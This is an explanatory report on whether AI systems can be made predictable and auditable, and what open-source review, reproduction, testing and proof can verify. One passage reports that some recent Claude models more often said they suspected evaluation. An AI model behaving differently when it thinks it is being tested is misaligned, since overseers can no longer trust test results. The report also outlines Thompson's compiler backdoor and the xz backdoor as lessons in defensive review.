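# Predictability and auditability as requirements for safe AI: what open-source review can and cannot verify

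## What predictability, auditability and open review mean

Writers on AI safety often demand that an advanced AI system be predictable and auditable. Predictability is how well someone can foresee what the system will do or what effects it will have. Auditability is whether someone other than the maker can get the evidence needed to check a claim about the system. The usual argument for both is that people can control a machine only if they can foresee its behaviour and inspect its workings. Some writers, including Bill Hibbard in his 2008 proposal for open-source AI, also want developers to publish those workings so that strangers can check them. The model for this is ordinary open-source software, where anyone can read the source code, meaning the instructions the programmers wrote, and report what is wrong with it. How well this kind of review works for AI depends on what reviewers can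 read.

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary lawsuit. A bank uses a machine-learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve, and a rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because it deliberately kept applicants' race from the algorithm. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been dropping steadily. When the system is tested with ten real applicants whom a separate panel of human judges rated equally qualified, it accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

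How much the court can find out depends on the kind of algorithm. If it is a complicated neural network, Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it may be nearly impossible to understand why, or even how, it sorts people by race. If it is a decision tree (a branching series of simple questions), an auditor who inspects it may discover that it uses the addresses of people who were born or once lived in mostly poor areas. The algorithm was not given anyone's race, but an address can carry much of the same information.

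The bank's defence is a true statement about the design, but it is the least useful evidence in the case. The approval statistics and the ten applicants show that something is wrong, but not what. Only inspecting the algorithm can explain the problem, and that is possible only if the algorithm is of a kind that a person can inspect.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky draw on cases like this to list requirements for software that takes over social functions from people: responsibility, transparency, auditability, incorruptibility and predictability. They add, only half joking, "a tendency to not make innocent victims scream with helpless frustration". Responsibility means that people can find someone to answer for a failure. Bureaucrats already use procedure to avoid blame, and a computer's disinterested verdict might protect them even better. Transparency means that a person who inspects the algorithm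 can see how it reaches its results. The two list auditability without explaining it, but it cannot be quite the same as transparency, since a bank could run a legible decision tree and let no outsider examine it.

Incorruptibility means that the system holds up against people who try to manipulate it. An airline luggage scanner, for example, must not miss a pistol because someone has packed a cleverly chosen shape beside it. Predictability means that the people under the system's authority can tell how it will treat them. The legal rule that judges follow precedent serves a similar purpose. It lets people write contracts knowing how the courts will execute them, though it may look perverse to an engineer. Anyone who wants to control a powerful machine also needs to distinguish predicting its actions from predicting the outcomes it brings about. The programmers of the chess computer Deep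 Blue had good reason to expect it to win, but could not foresee its individual moves.

### Who writes what in a neural network

The mortgage case depends on a rule that nobody at the bank wrote down. Looking at how developers make a system helps explain how it can contain such a rule.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes, or "neurons". Each connection has a strength, a number called its weight. In the simplest version, a node takes the numbers *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on from the layer before it, multiplies each by the weight of its connection, adds the results, and passes on *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …), where *f* is a simple fixed function. Programmers choose the function, the number of nodes and how the layers connect, and write the code that does the arithmetic, but a training program sets the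 weights, which typically start as random numbers. The program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, shifts all the weights a little in that direction, and moves on to the next example.

Suppose the bank's model was a network of this sort, trained on the bank's own past decisions, with income, debts and former addresses as inputs. The source code would use the same instruction to multiply each input by its weights, whether the input was income or an address, and would not mention poor districts. If addresses helped to reproduce the old decisions, training would have adjusted the weights to use them. The rule the court is looking for would then exist only as a pattern in those weights, probably spread over many of them, and an expert witness could read every line of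 the source code without finding anything to refute the bank's defence.

The same division of labour holds for the large language models behind today's chatbots, but their training has more stages. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents these stages in unusual detail for six models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. In pre-training, the largest model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Mid-training continued this on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. In post-training, the team trained separate copies of the model in five domains, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. Each copy attempted tasks, a checking program scored the results, and the training program adjusted the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The team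 then merged the five sets of weights into one, which took a few minutes, and finished with a round of training on demonstrations. The finished model consists of about 379 billion numbers, which take up 758 gigabytes.

People wrote the code for all this, which is published in 17 repositories (collections of program files). They also wrote much of the data, but about 10 trillion tokens of the pre-training text are synthetic, which means that software, including other models, produced them. Nobody wrote the weights. The developers influence them by choosing the data and deciding what the checking program rewards, then have to test the resulting model to find out how it behaves. The K2 Team found that long training had left two of the smaller models prone to repeating themselves in loops. The team gathered examples of the looping output and trained the models further, whereas a programmer with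 an ordinary bug would have looked for the faulty line of code.

Users seldom interact with a model's weights directly. They use a service built around the model, and people write most of that service as well. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists what the service may contain: a system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before the user's own words), filters on inputs and outputs, web search, and sometimes several models. Providers keep much of this hidden, so an outsider who sees an odd answer cannot tell whether it came from the model or from the rest of the service.

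Two products that Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 show how much a service can differ from the model behind it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are "the same underlying model" with different safeguards. Fable, the public version, has filters that block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that older models answer the blocked requests, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A question to Fable may therefore be answered by any of three models. Such substitutions are not common. For the first Fable, in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put them at under 5% of sessions on average. But a reviewer who makes a claim about "Fable" still has to specify whether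 it concerns the underlying model or the whole product, including its filters and fallback models.

### Degrees of openness

What an outsider can check depends first on what the developer makes available. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models with everything published. Newer models have already replaced some of their examples, such as Claude 4 and GPT-5, but the levels still apply, and three of them matter most in arguments about review.

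Claude Fable 5.2 is available only as a service. People outside Anthropic can send it inputs and read its outputs, which reviewers call black-box access.

An open-weight model, such as MiniMax M3, is one whose weights anyone can download. With enough hardware, a reviewer can run the model on their own computers, inspect the values inside the network as it runs, and alter it to see what changes. This is called white-box access. Under the definition in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), an open-weight release need not include the training data, the training code or the procedures used to filter the data, and its licence may not meet open-source standards.

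K2-Horizon is fully open, meaning that its makers released the training data and training code as well as the weights. They also published 380 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at successive points of training, so that researchers can study how the models developed. There is a small gap in the release, because the 21.6 terabytes of published data are all pre-training text. For the later stages, the team points to the programs that others can use to generate the data again.

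Releases as complete as this are unusual. Ai2, an American research institute that published a set of small, fully open models in November 2026, says researchers often get only the final weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that, among downloads of openly released models, the share going to models whose makers disclosed the training data fell from over 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

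The phrase "open source" is ambiguous because people apply it both to fully open models and to models that release only their weights. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that even the official definition, from the Open Source Initiative, requires "sufficiently detailed data information" but not necessarily the complete data. A description of the bank's loan records might mention that they include addresses, but a reviewer couldn't use it to check how strongly address correlated with refusal.

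### Four claims that "verified" may cover

To verify a claim is to establish that it is true by evidence that does not rest on the maker's word. When someone calls an AI system verified, or says that openness makes it verifiable, they may have any of these claims in mind:

1. The code does what its makers say it does.
2. The model came out of the training that its makers declared, with that data and that procedure.
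3. The model now answering users is the one that the reviewers examined.
4. The model behaves safely.

Open-source review is best suited to verifying Claim 1, the claim that the bank could have proved in court. The program did not use race as an input.

Claim 2 is about a past event, perhaps one that took months and thousands of chips. A fully open release gives outsiders all or most of the materials they need to repeat it. The founder of the institute behind K2-Horizon told Reuters that researchers could retrace the development and reproduce the results, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). The Swiss AI Initiative describes the data, code, weights and methods of its fully open model, Apertus, as "all documented and reproducible". Both are makers' statements that other people could reproduce the work, and they become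 evidence once other people have done so.

Claim 3 is nearly a formality for anyone who runs downloaded weights, since they can keep a copy and go on using it. Users of a service have to trust that the model's name still refers to the same model. Michaelov and colleagues cite tests in which the ability of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to recognise prime numbers differed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Providers sometimes change the model without changing the name that users request. Google scheduled requests for two of its Gemini 2.5 models to go to newer models from 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), which drew on Google's own notice. Programs that request the old model by name would keep working but get different answers. Any safety finding applies to the model that the reviewers examined, so without claim 3 it may not apply to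 the one in use.

Claim 4 is the one most people care about, and it is by far the hardest to state. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines an audit as a review of whether something conforms to relevant standards, so an audit requires that such standards exist. A standard for the bank is easy to write (equally qualified applicants get the same answer, whatever their race), and ten applicants were enough to show a breach. For a general assistant that millions of people use for purposes its makers never thought of, nobody has a complete list of what it must not do, let alone a way to test every case. Test results can also mislead. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being evaluated. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

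The first three claims together do not establish the fourth, although much of the appeal of open review seems to rest on the feeling that they do. The mortgage case is a counterexample. The code ignored race, as promised. The bank may well have trained the model on exactly the records it declared, and the model before the court may be the one that turned the applicant down, but it still discriminated. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. After discussing why a system under human control should be predictable, this report covers the ways of getting that evidence in turn: reading the code, repeating the training, identifying the running model, testing it, inspecting the trained network, and proving that it has some property.

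## Why a system under control should be predictable

Controlling a system means deciding in advance which of its possible actions it will take. Suppose the bank in the mortgage case has several models to choose from. It can't choose sensibly without some idea of which applicants each model would accept. Without that, it can only deploy one, wait for complaints and correct the model afterwards, by which time some applicants have lost the house they wanted. More generally, people need forecasts to choose what a system will do, and if nobody can make them, people can correct the system only after it has acted.

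Correcting errors as they appear is sometimes enough to control a system. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, because it measures the temperature and reacts before anyone gets cold. It does depend on one prediction, that turning on the heating will warm the room. Prediction matters more when mistakes are serious or permanent, or when a system acts faster than people can check it, because it gives people options they would not otherwise have. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, an essay on how safety problems grow with capability, mentions some of these options: putting the AI where its actions would do no harm, changing it, or deciding not to build it.

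Bostrom and Yudkowsky use judges' duty to follow precedent to argue for predictability for the people subject to a system, not the people running it. In their view, the law has to provide a predictable environment in which citizens can make the best of their own lives, not necessarily optimise society. A bank that retrained its model every week might make slightly better loans but leave a couple who have saved for two years unable to tell whether they have saved enough. The couple want to predict one decision, while the bank's managers may care very little about that decision and much more about predicting an outcome, the number of loans that go bad over the year.

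### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

Even the makers of a sufficiently capable system may be unable to predict its individual decisions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. To know all its moves in advance, the programmers would have had to enter a move for every possible position, and there are far too many positions. Even if they could have done so, Deep Blue would have played only the moves they thought good, and they were not champions themselves. To build a program that played better than they did, they had to give up knowing its moves in advance. Arbital's online reference entry *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves.

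The programmers did have good reason to predict that the moves would tend to lead to positions that the rules of chess count as wins. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives an everyday example. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will end up at the airport, and you would predict the same if your friend lived across town and took a different route. You are confident because you believe that your friend is trying to reach the airport and knows how to get there. If the first belief is wrong, and your friend thinks you want the railway station, they will drive you there just as efficiently.

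A forecast that a system will reach its goal is less reassuring in the real world than in chess, where any legal route to a win is acceptable. A driver can reach the airport by driving along the pavement, for example, and endanger pedestrians on the way. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, points out that endless paths lead to any desirable state of the world and claims that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects.

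Bostrom and Yudkowsky start with machines whose uses and failures designers can list. The designers of a nuclear reactor imagine valves failing and the core overheating, and build it so that these events are not catastrophic. The designers of a toaster plan for bread. Only they know that it is for making toast, and if someone puts cloth in it, the cloth may catch fire. A general AI would work in thousands of settings that neither its designers nor its users had imagined, so no list of approved behaviours would cover them. The designers would have to define good behaviour by its consequences, requiring the AI to do only what will not harm people. The AI could meet that requirement only if it could work out the consequences of its actions.

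Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that it is awkward to call a system safe without being able to predict what it will do. They compare this to an aircraft engineer who has no idea how the plane will fly, or whether it will flap its wings, but insists that the design is very safe. But they doubt that a general intelligence can come with any other kind of guarantee. Inspectors might establish that it is searching for solutions people would call ethical without being able to predict which one it will find. This is a guarantee only if their procedure never passes an unsafe system. Verification then requires establishing what the system is trying to do, rather than showing that it behaves safely in every setting.

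Deep Blue's programmers knew what their machine was trying to do because they had written the goal into it. The makers of a language model don't write its goal, if it has one, and training may give it a different goal from the one they intended. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment* considers three ways to learn a system's goal: train the system so that its goal falls within a narrow, known range, inspect its internals, or infer the goal from how it behaves in a secure environment. The essay also concedes that people who rely on the goal instead of predicting the system's actions give up control over what happens next, so they need to be extremely confident about the goal.

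That confidence has to grow with the system's abilities, for a reason the essay takes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021). Suppose people care about many features of the world, and the system's objective includes only some of them. Under plausible assumptions, pushing the incomplete objective far enough makes people worse off, with no limit on how much worse. A weak system with a slightly wrong goal may never get that far, but a strong one might. Predicting a system's goals instead of its actions therefore replaces millions of forecasts with one that has to be very accurate.

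### Can anyone prove what an AI intends?

Yudkowsky wanted more than inspection, and in 2006 he proposed an effort to design an AI that people could prove would stay friendly towards humans, however long it evolved. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, answered on 15 September in a blog post, *Unprovability of Friendly AI*. According to Hibbard's *Open Source AI*, Legg offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove only that the AI would keep its friendly intentions.

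Legg's blog argument does not seem to hold up. Even the blogger Artir, who is sceptical of provable friendliness, writes in *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* that the sketch turned out not to be solid. Legg did publish a narrower result that year about programs that learn to predict sequences. *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that beyond a moderate level of complexity, the mathematical analysis of such programs runs into Gödel incompleteness, which means that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Very powerful predictors exist, but mathematicians cannot find them by proving that they work.

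Legg's theorem leaves open the possibility of proving that *if* an AI is powerful, *then* it is safe, though it doesn't help anyone construct the proof. A commenter on Artir's post pointed out that proving an AI is both powerful and safe requires proving that it is powerful, which may be impossible, but proving the conditional does not.

Yudkowsky stated his aim more exactly a few years later, in a comment that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel quotes in the blog post *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010). The proof would cover only what happens inside the "highly deterministic environment of a CPU". It would establish something like "this AI will try to maximize this goal function given its beliefs", and that the AI would preserve this whole property, including the part about preserving it, whenever it modified itself. The proof would not establish that the AI's beliefs are true, so it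 would still hold for an AI with an impeccable goal that poisoned people because it was wrong about a drug's side effects.

Goertzel distinguishes an AI that is "internally" friendly from one that is "physically" friendly, and doubts that anyone can formalise the link between them. His extreme example is a galaxy containing aliens who destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ above 1,000. Creating such a being would then be fatal to humanity, even if it were a provably well-meaning AI. One can rule out such cases by assumption, but the proof then depends on the assumptions. Goertzel compares such a proof to one that a nineteenth-century physicist could have given, from the laws accepted at the time, that nuclear weapons were impossible.

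Hibbard replied to Yudkowsky that a constraint on an AI's intentions is still a constraint on the physical world, because a computer has to implement those intentions in its memory and processor. So if nobody can prove that the AI will achieve a given constraint on the physical world, Hibbard argued, nobody can prove that it will keep a constraint on its own intentions either.

Strictly speaking he is right, but the objection applies to every proof about software. A proof that a program sorts a list correctly also assumes that the processor works. Programmers accept this assumption because it is small and specific, and because they can test processors, run two side by side and measure how often they fail. They can't check a forecast of everything an AI will achieve in the world in any of these ways. The assumption about hardware is harder to accept when the software is clever enough to interfere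 with its own hardware, or valuable enough for someone else to try. When Goertzel sketched a theorem about an AI that keeps its goals while rewriting itself, he had to assume that a fixed component judged the goals correctly and that "no one messes with the underlying hardware".

Self-modification caused trouble even within the mathematics. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes the obstacle. If an AI accepts a successor only after proving things about it, then in the most obvious design each successor seems to end up with a weaker proof system than its predecessor. The cause is again a relative of Gödel's theorem: a consistent formal system cannot in general vouch for its own proofs, but it can vouch for those of a weaker one. Paul Christiano's idea was to let the system assign probabilities to statements that it could neither prove nor disprove, including statements about its own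 probabilities. For a statement φ with probability *P*(φ), the aim was

(*a* < *P*(φ) < *b*) ⇒ *P*(*a* < *P*(‘φ’) < *b*) = 1

If the probability that the system assigns to φ lies strictly between *a* and *b*, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. A system of ordinary logic cannot identify which of its own statements are true in the corresponding way. This was a promising piece of the theory, but proving anything about an AI that someone could run would have taken more work.

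In a 2009 post that *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* reproduces in part, Shane Legg wrote that a single, centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system would almost certainly fail, and that funding several promising teams would be better. Michael Wilson, a developer writing on a mailing list about general AI, preferred proof where it was available, but also wanted many layers of redundancy "just to be sure".

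Hibbard used the dispute to argue for publishing AI designs. If no proof is possible, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws in the design. If a proof is possible, publication still helps, because published proofs often contain errors, and readers can find them and check that the design meets the proof's conditions. Both arguments assume that readers could find the intentions in the design. That was reasonable for the AI Yudkowsky had in mind, which had an explicit goal function. It is much less reasonable for a network like K2-Horizon's largest model, because its trained weights, not its published design, determine its behaviour.

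### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims to prove that the limit on predicting actions is absolute. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently" predict which actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know the objectives. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
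2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, which is a contradiction.

Step 2 is Arbital's observation about Deep Blue and seems fine, but step 3 has a problem. Someone who owns an exact copy of a chess program, running under identical conditions, can feed each position to the copy and learn the move before the original makes it. They could beat a grandmaster this way, but nobody would call them a great chess player. The person and the copy together do play as well as the program, but counting them together removes the contradiction in step 4, because the definition compares the superintelligence with people, not with people who have a copy of it. The proof works only if the forecaster must work out every decision unaided.

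To be useful for predicting a system's behavior, a copy must run faster than the original or start earlier, receive the same inputs, and draw the same random numbers if the system uses any. It may forecast the answer to a question well but a month's work in the world badly, because the forecaster would also need copies of everyone the system deals with. Users of a service such as Claude Fable 5.2 cannot make a copy because they don't have the weights.

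Even unaided, people can predict some of what a smarter agent does. A beginner can see that a strong chess program will take a checkmate in one move. People can also often predict a property of an answer they couldn't produce themselves. If you ask a competent program for the prime factors of 8,633, you can be sure it will return two numbers whose product is 8,633, even if you couldn't have found 89 and 97. Yampolskiy accepts this in principle. He writes that unpredictability doesn't rule out statistical forecasts that are better than chance, and he cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are simple grid-based programs. Nobody can work out exactly how these automata will evolve without running every step, but their large-scale behaviour is sometimes easy to calculate.

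He still concludes that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI" impossible for ever, but the proof supports this only with a further premise, that some of the actions people fail to predict could do harm. In Arbital's example, a novice facing the best chess program can't predict its moves but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. For safety, a bound like this on a system's behaviour can be more useful than a forecast of what it will do. Bounds are harder to find for a system with wider reach. People can be fairly confident about them in domains whose rules they know well. For example, no amount of intelligence will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. They have less reason for confidence about human psychology, because people keep discovering new ways to manipulate one another, and a system that talks to millions of people is constantly working in that domain.

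*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment* tries to repair the proof by tying intelligence to the quality of an agent's model of its surroundings. If agent B is less intelligent than agent A, B has the worse model and cannot use it to reproduce the results of A's better one. The essay argues that B is unlikely to make up for this by being simpler or faster, because whatever pressures made A intelligent probably made it efficient as well. But an agent with a worse model of the world in general need not have a worse model of A. A reviewer who has A's weights knows something about A that agents without them do not. The essay's more modest claim, that prediction gets gradually harder as systems get more capable, is easier to believe and doesn't need the proof.

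The remaining part of Yampolskiy's result is still important because it means nobody should expect to approve a highly capable system by checking each of its future actions. He quotes a principle, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, that an agent designing another agent has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the other agent will do. He also quotes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who suggest that inspecting a smarter agent's design may still let people predict the consequences of running it.

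### When predictability is a weakness

People can also have good reasons not to want a fully predictable system. Someone who knows exactly how an airport's luggage scanner responds can test shapes at home until one hides a pistol, then use it wherever that scanner is installed. If the bank published its precise rule about former addresses, some applicants would soon lie about where they used to live. This conflicts directly with the legal argument, because the information that lets honest applicants plan also lets dishonest ones cheat. Random searches partly resolve the conflict, since passengers can't predict who will be searched but the airport can estimate roughly how many pistols it will find.

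A system with fixed behaviour may also go wrong when the situation changes, as a toaster may if someone leaves a cloth in it. Mike Tintner, one of Goertzel's correspondents, raised a similar objection to fixed goals. He argued that humans can convert from one religion or politics to another, and that a machine that could not revise its goals as drastically would be "just another dressed-up narrow AI". Goertzel replied with the example of a man whose only aim is to please an alien god on a mountain. If the god tells him to do new science and cure suffering, he can be as inventive as he likes in obeying.

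The reply works for Tintner's point about creativity, but it leaves all the difficulty to the god, the component that judges the goals. Because the world changes, Goertzel says, that component would have to update the goals' details while keeping to their spirit, which is "a very subjective thing". He suspected that this would be harder than proving that the goals stay fixed. A machine whose goals never changed would be predictable, but it might act wrongly in unfamiliar circumstances.

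### What aviation asks of software

Civil aviation has working rules for making software predictable. DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011, sets out how developers can satisfy regulators that an aircraft's software does what it should and nothing else. Developers start with requirements for the software, break them into more detailed ones, and trace each requirement to code and tests. They must also explain any code that they can't trace back to a requirement. The standard is stricter for software whose failure could cause more harm.

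Developers must also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests run. For the most critical software, they have to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Take a rule that sounds an alarm if the wheels are up and the aircraft is below 500 feet. Three tests are enough: wheels up at 300 feet (alarm), wheels down at 300 feet (silence), and wheels up at 800 feet (silence). If tests derived from the requirements don't run a line of code, either a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line is unnecessary.

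Measuring code coverage and tracing code to requirements reveal almost nothing about the bank's neural network. The program performs the same multiplications and additions for every applicant, so a single application can exercise practically all of the code without showing how the network uses applicants' addresses. An engineer can trace the instruction "multiply each input by its weight" to a requirement, but not the weight itself.

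In many networks, the fixed function in each node outputs zero for any negative sum, so a node is either on or off for a given input. Counting the possible combinations of on and off nodes is more informative than counting lines of code. Testers could try to cover these combinations, but a network with only 100 such nodes has up to 2¹⁰⁰ of them, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years, although many can never occur.

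The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing a substitute called "learning assurance". Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, control and document the training, and measure how well the model performs on data it was not trained on. EASA's March 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but only if the model's weights stay fixed after approval. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and invited comments into early 2026.

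Under DO-178C, an engineer can point to the line of code that triggers an alarm and say when it will run. Learning assurance instead supports a claim about how often a model errs under stated conditions. If the aircraft flies into weather that the data did not represent, that error rate no longer applies, and something else on board has to detect the change in conditions.

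## What reading the source code can establish

People write the rules of an ordinary program, so a reviewer can compare those rules with what the program ought to do. Suppose a bank's policy allows loans of up to four times an applicant's income, and a programmer writes "approve if loan < 4 × income". The program will refuse anyone who asks for exactly four times their income. A reviewer can find this mistake without running the program, identify whom it affects, and fix it by changing one symbol. The reviewer needs the bank's policy as well as the code, because the line looks correct on its own.

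Reading the code also shows which facts about an applicant the program takes in and where it starts to treat applicants differently. If the code handles all loans below the limit the same way, a reviewer can test one and know what happens to the rest.

### How many people read it

The programmer Eric Raymond made the best-known case for publishing source code in his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. His slogan, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", means that if enough people use and read a program, almost any fault will soon be obvious to one of them. Publishing the code allows people to look for faults, but it does not ensure that enough of them will.

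The Heartbleed bug, which became public in 2014, shows how much those two numbers can differ. The bug was in OpenSSL, an open-source library that much of the web used to encrypt traffic. To check that a connection was still alive, one computer could send another a short message and a number giving the message's length, and the other would send the message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct, an omission that took a few lines of code to fix. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to that byte in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

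*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2016) points out that the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL was a common kind of programming error. It passed the project's own vetting, then went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read. The best commercial tools for finding this class of error also missed it, because its structure differed slightly from the patterns they were designed to detect.

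Raymond's supporters can reply that a reader did eventually find the OpenSSL bug. Neel Mehta of Google found it while reading the code line by line, and a Finnish security company found it independently at about the same time while working on its testing tools. But such reading is slow and specialised, and OpenSSL had only a handful of people to do it.

AI tools may change this. In January 2026 the OpenSSL project released fixes for twelve vulnerabilities, and the security company AISLE said its AI system had found all of them. Some dated from the 1990s, so reviewers had missed them both in the ordinary open-source review Raymond described and in the much closer scrutiny that followed Heartbleed. People still have to check what such tools report. That same month Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source project curl, stopped paying rewards for reported vulnerabilities because people were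 sending so many worthless reports written with AI.

Honest mistakes are also easier to find than flaws someone has hidden on purpose. Kroll and colleagues mention the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants try to write programs that look innocent to other programmers but secretly do something harmful, such as miscounting votes or leaking information. Some entries hide the harmful behavior very well.

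### When the program differs from its source

People read source code, but computers run machine code, which a program called a compiler produces from the source. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how to use the compiler to hide a backdoor from anyone reading the source:

1. Alter the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
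2. Alter it further so that whenever it compiles a compiler, it adds both alterations to the new one.
3. Compile this source once, install the resulting compiler, and put the clean source code back.

From then on, anyone who compiles the clean login program gets one that accepts the secret password. Compiling a new compiler from its clean source doesn't help, because the installed compiler adds the malicious code to the new one. A reviewer could read all the source code for both programs without finding that code.

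An attacker using the name Jia Tan spent about two years doing useful work on xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, and became one of its maintainers. Two releases in early 2024 then contained a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on some Linux servers. Most of the malicious code was disguised as compressed test data, which nobody would expect to read. The script that unpacked it was in the packaged download that Linux distributors used, but not in the public repository, where a reviewer would normally look.

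Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor because logins on his test machine were taking half a second too long. The program's behaviour prompted him to investigate, and he could trace the delay to its cause because so much of the software was open.

Reproducible builds are a partial remedy. Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files, because build tools record details such as the time and folder names. Developers can remove these differences and publish exact instructions, so that anyone who follows them gets the same program, bit for bit. If several unconnected people get exactly the file that the developer distributes, it is very unlikely that someone added anything to the program during the build.

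This would not have caught the xz backdoor on its own, because distributors who built the program from the packaged download would all have got the same backdoor. They would also have needed to compare the download with the repository. It also does not defeat Thompson's attack if everyone starts with the same infected compiler. The security researcher David A. Wheeler devised a test for this case. A tester compiles the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the original compiler is uninfected, the final file should match it exactly. An attacker could fool this test only by infecting both compilers.

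With enough effort, reviewers can check that ordinary software was built from the source code they read. For a learned system, they would also have to check how the weights were produced, since these come from training rather than a compiler. Repeating the training is the nearest equivalent to a reproducible build, but it costs far more.

### One program, two sets of weights

Take a much simplified version of the model in the mortgage case:

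approve if *w*₁ × income + *w*₂ × postcode > 50

Income is in thousands of dollars. Postcode is 1 for addresses in one district, where most residents are black, and 0 everywhere else. Ann lives in the district and Ben doesn't, and each earns $60,000.

If training sets *w*₁ to 1 and *w*₂ to 0, both applicants score 60 and get their loans. If it sets *w*₁ to 1 and *w*₂ to −20, Ben still scores 60 but Ann scores 40, and the bank turns her down. The two systems have identical source code, so a reviewer cannot tell them apart by reading it.

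The code shows that the address is an input, so the reviewer has good reason to ask what the system does with it. If the program took in only income, no value of *w*₁ could make it treat Ann and Ben differently. A reviewer can therefore learn from the code what information a learned system receives, what kind of answer it gives, and what the surrounding program can do with that answer. These facts limit what the system can do, but within those limits its behaviour depends on the weights.

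Here the reviewer could ask for the two numbers and see the penalty at once. They would still need population figures to recognise it as racial discrimination, because neither the code nor the weights show who lives in the district. In a large network, no single weight represents the postcode, so the reviewer could not find the penalty by reading the weights.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

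Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing the source code of an automated decision system is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that the process is fair. They wrote about decisions such as loan approvals, tax audits and visa lotteries. Legal scholars had been calling for more transparency in such systems for twenty years, and publishing the source code was the obvious way to provide it.

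Reading the source code is insufficient partly because, as the two-weight example illustrates, a machine-learning system's code shows how it learns but not the rule it has learned. The other reasons also apply to ordinary software. A program may behave differently depending on the time of day, the files on the computer or the version of another program it relies on. Someone who has read a published rule may also still not know whether anyone used it in their own case.

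Source code is especially hard to use as evidence that a result was produced fairly when the program makes random choices. Suppose a tax office publishes the program that picks people at random for an audit. An official with a grudge could run it repeatedly until a particular name came up. The published code would be genuine, and a single honest run could have produced the same result.

There is also a mathematical limit. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. A related theorem by Henry Rice shows that no general method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property. People can still prove properties of particular programs. Given this limit, Kroll and colleagues recommend that developers who want others to be able to verify a property design the program from the start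 so that the property is easy to check.

Disclosing source code is often unnecessary because cryptography can provide part of the same assurance. Before a visa lottery, the government could publish a cryptographic commitment to its program and secret random numbers, which would keep them hidden but prevent the government from changing them later. It could then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the results came from that program and those numbers, without revealing either. Applicants would know that the same rule had applied to all of them, even without seeing it.

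Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity, and say it doesn't make the rule a good one. A bank that refused Ann by setting *w*₂ to −20 would meet this standard if it used the same formula for everybody.

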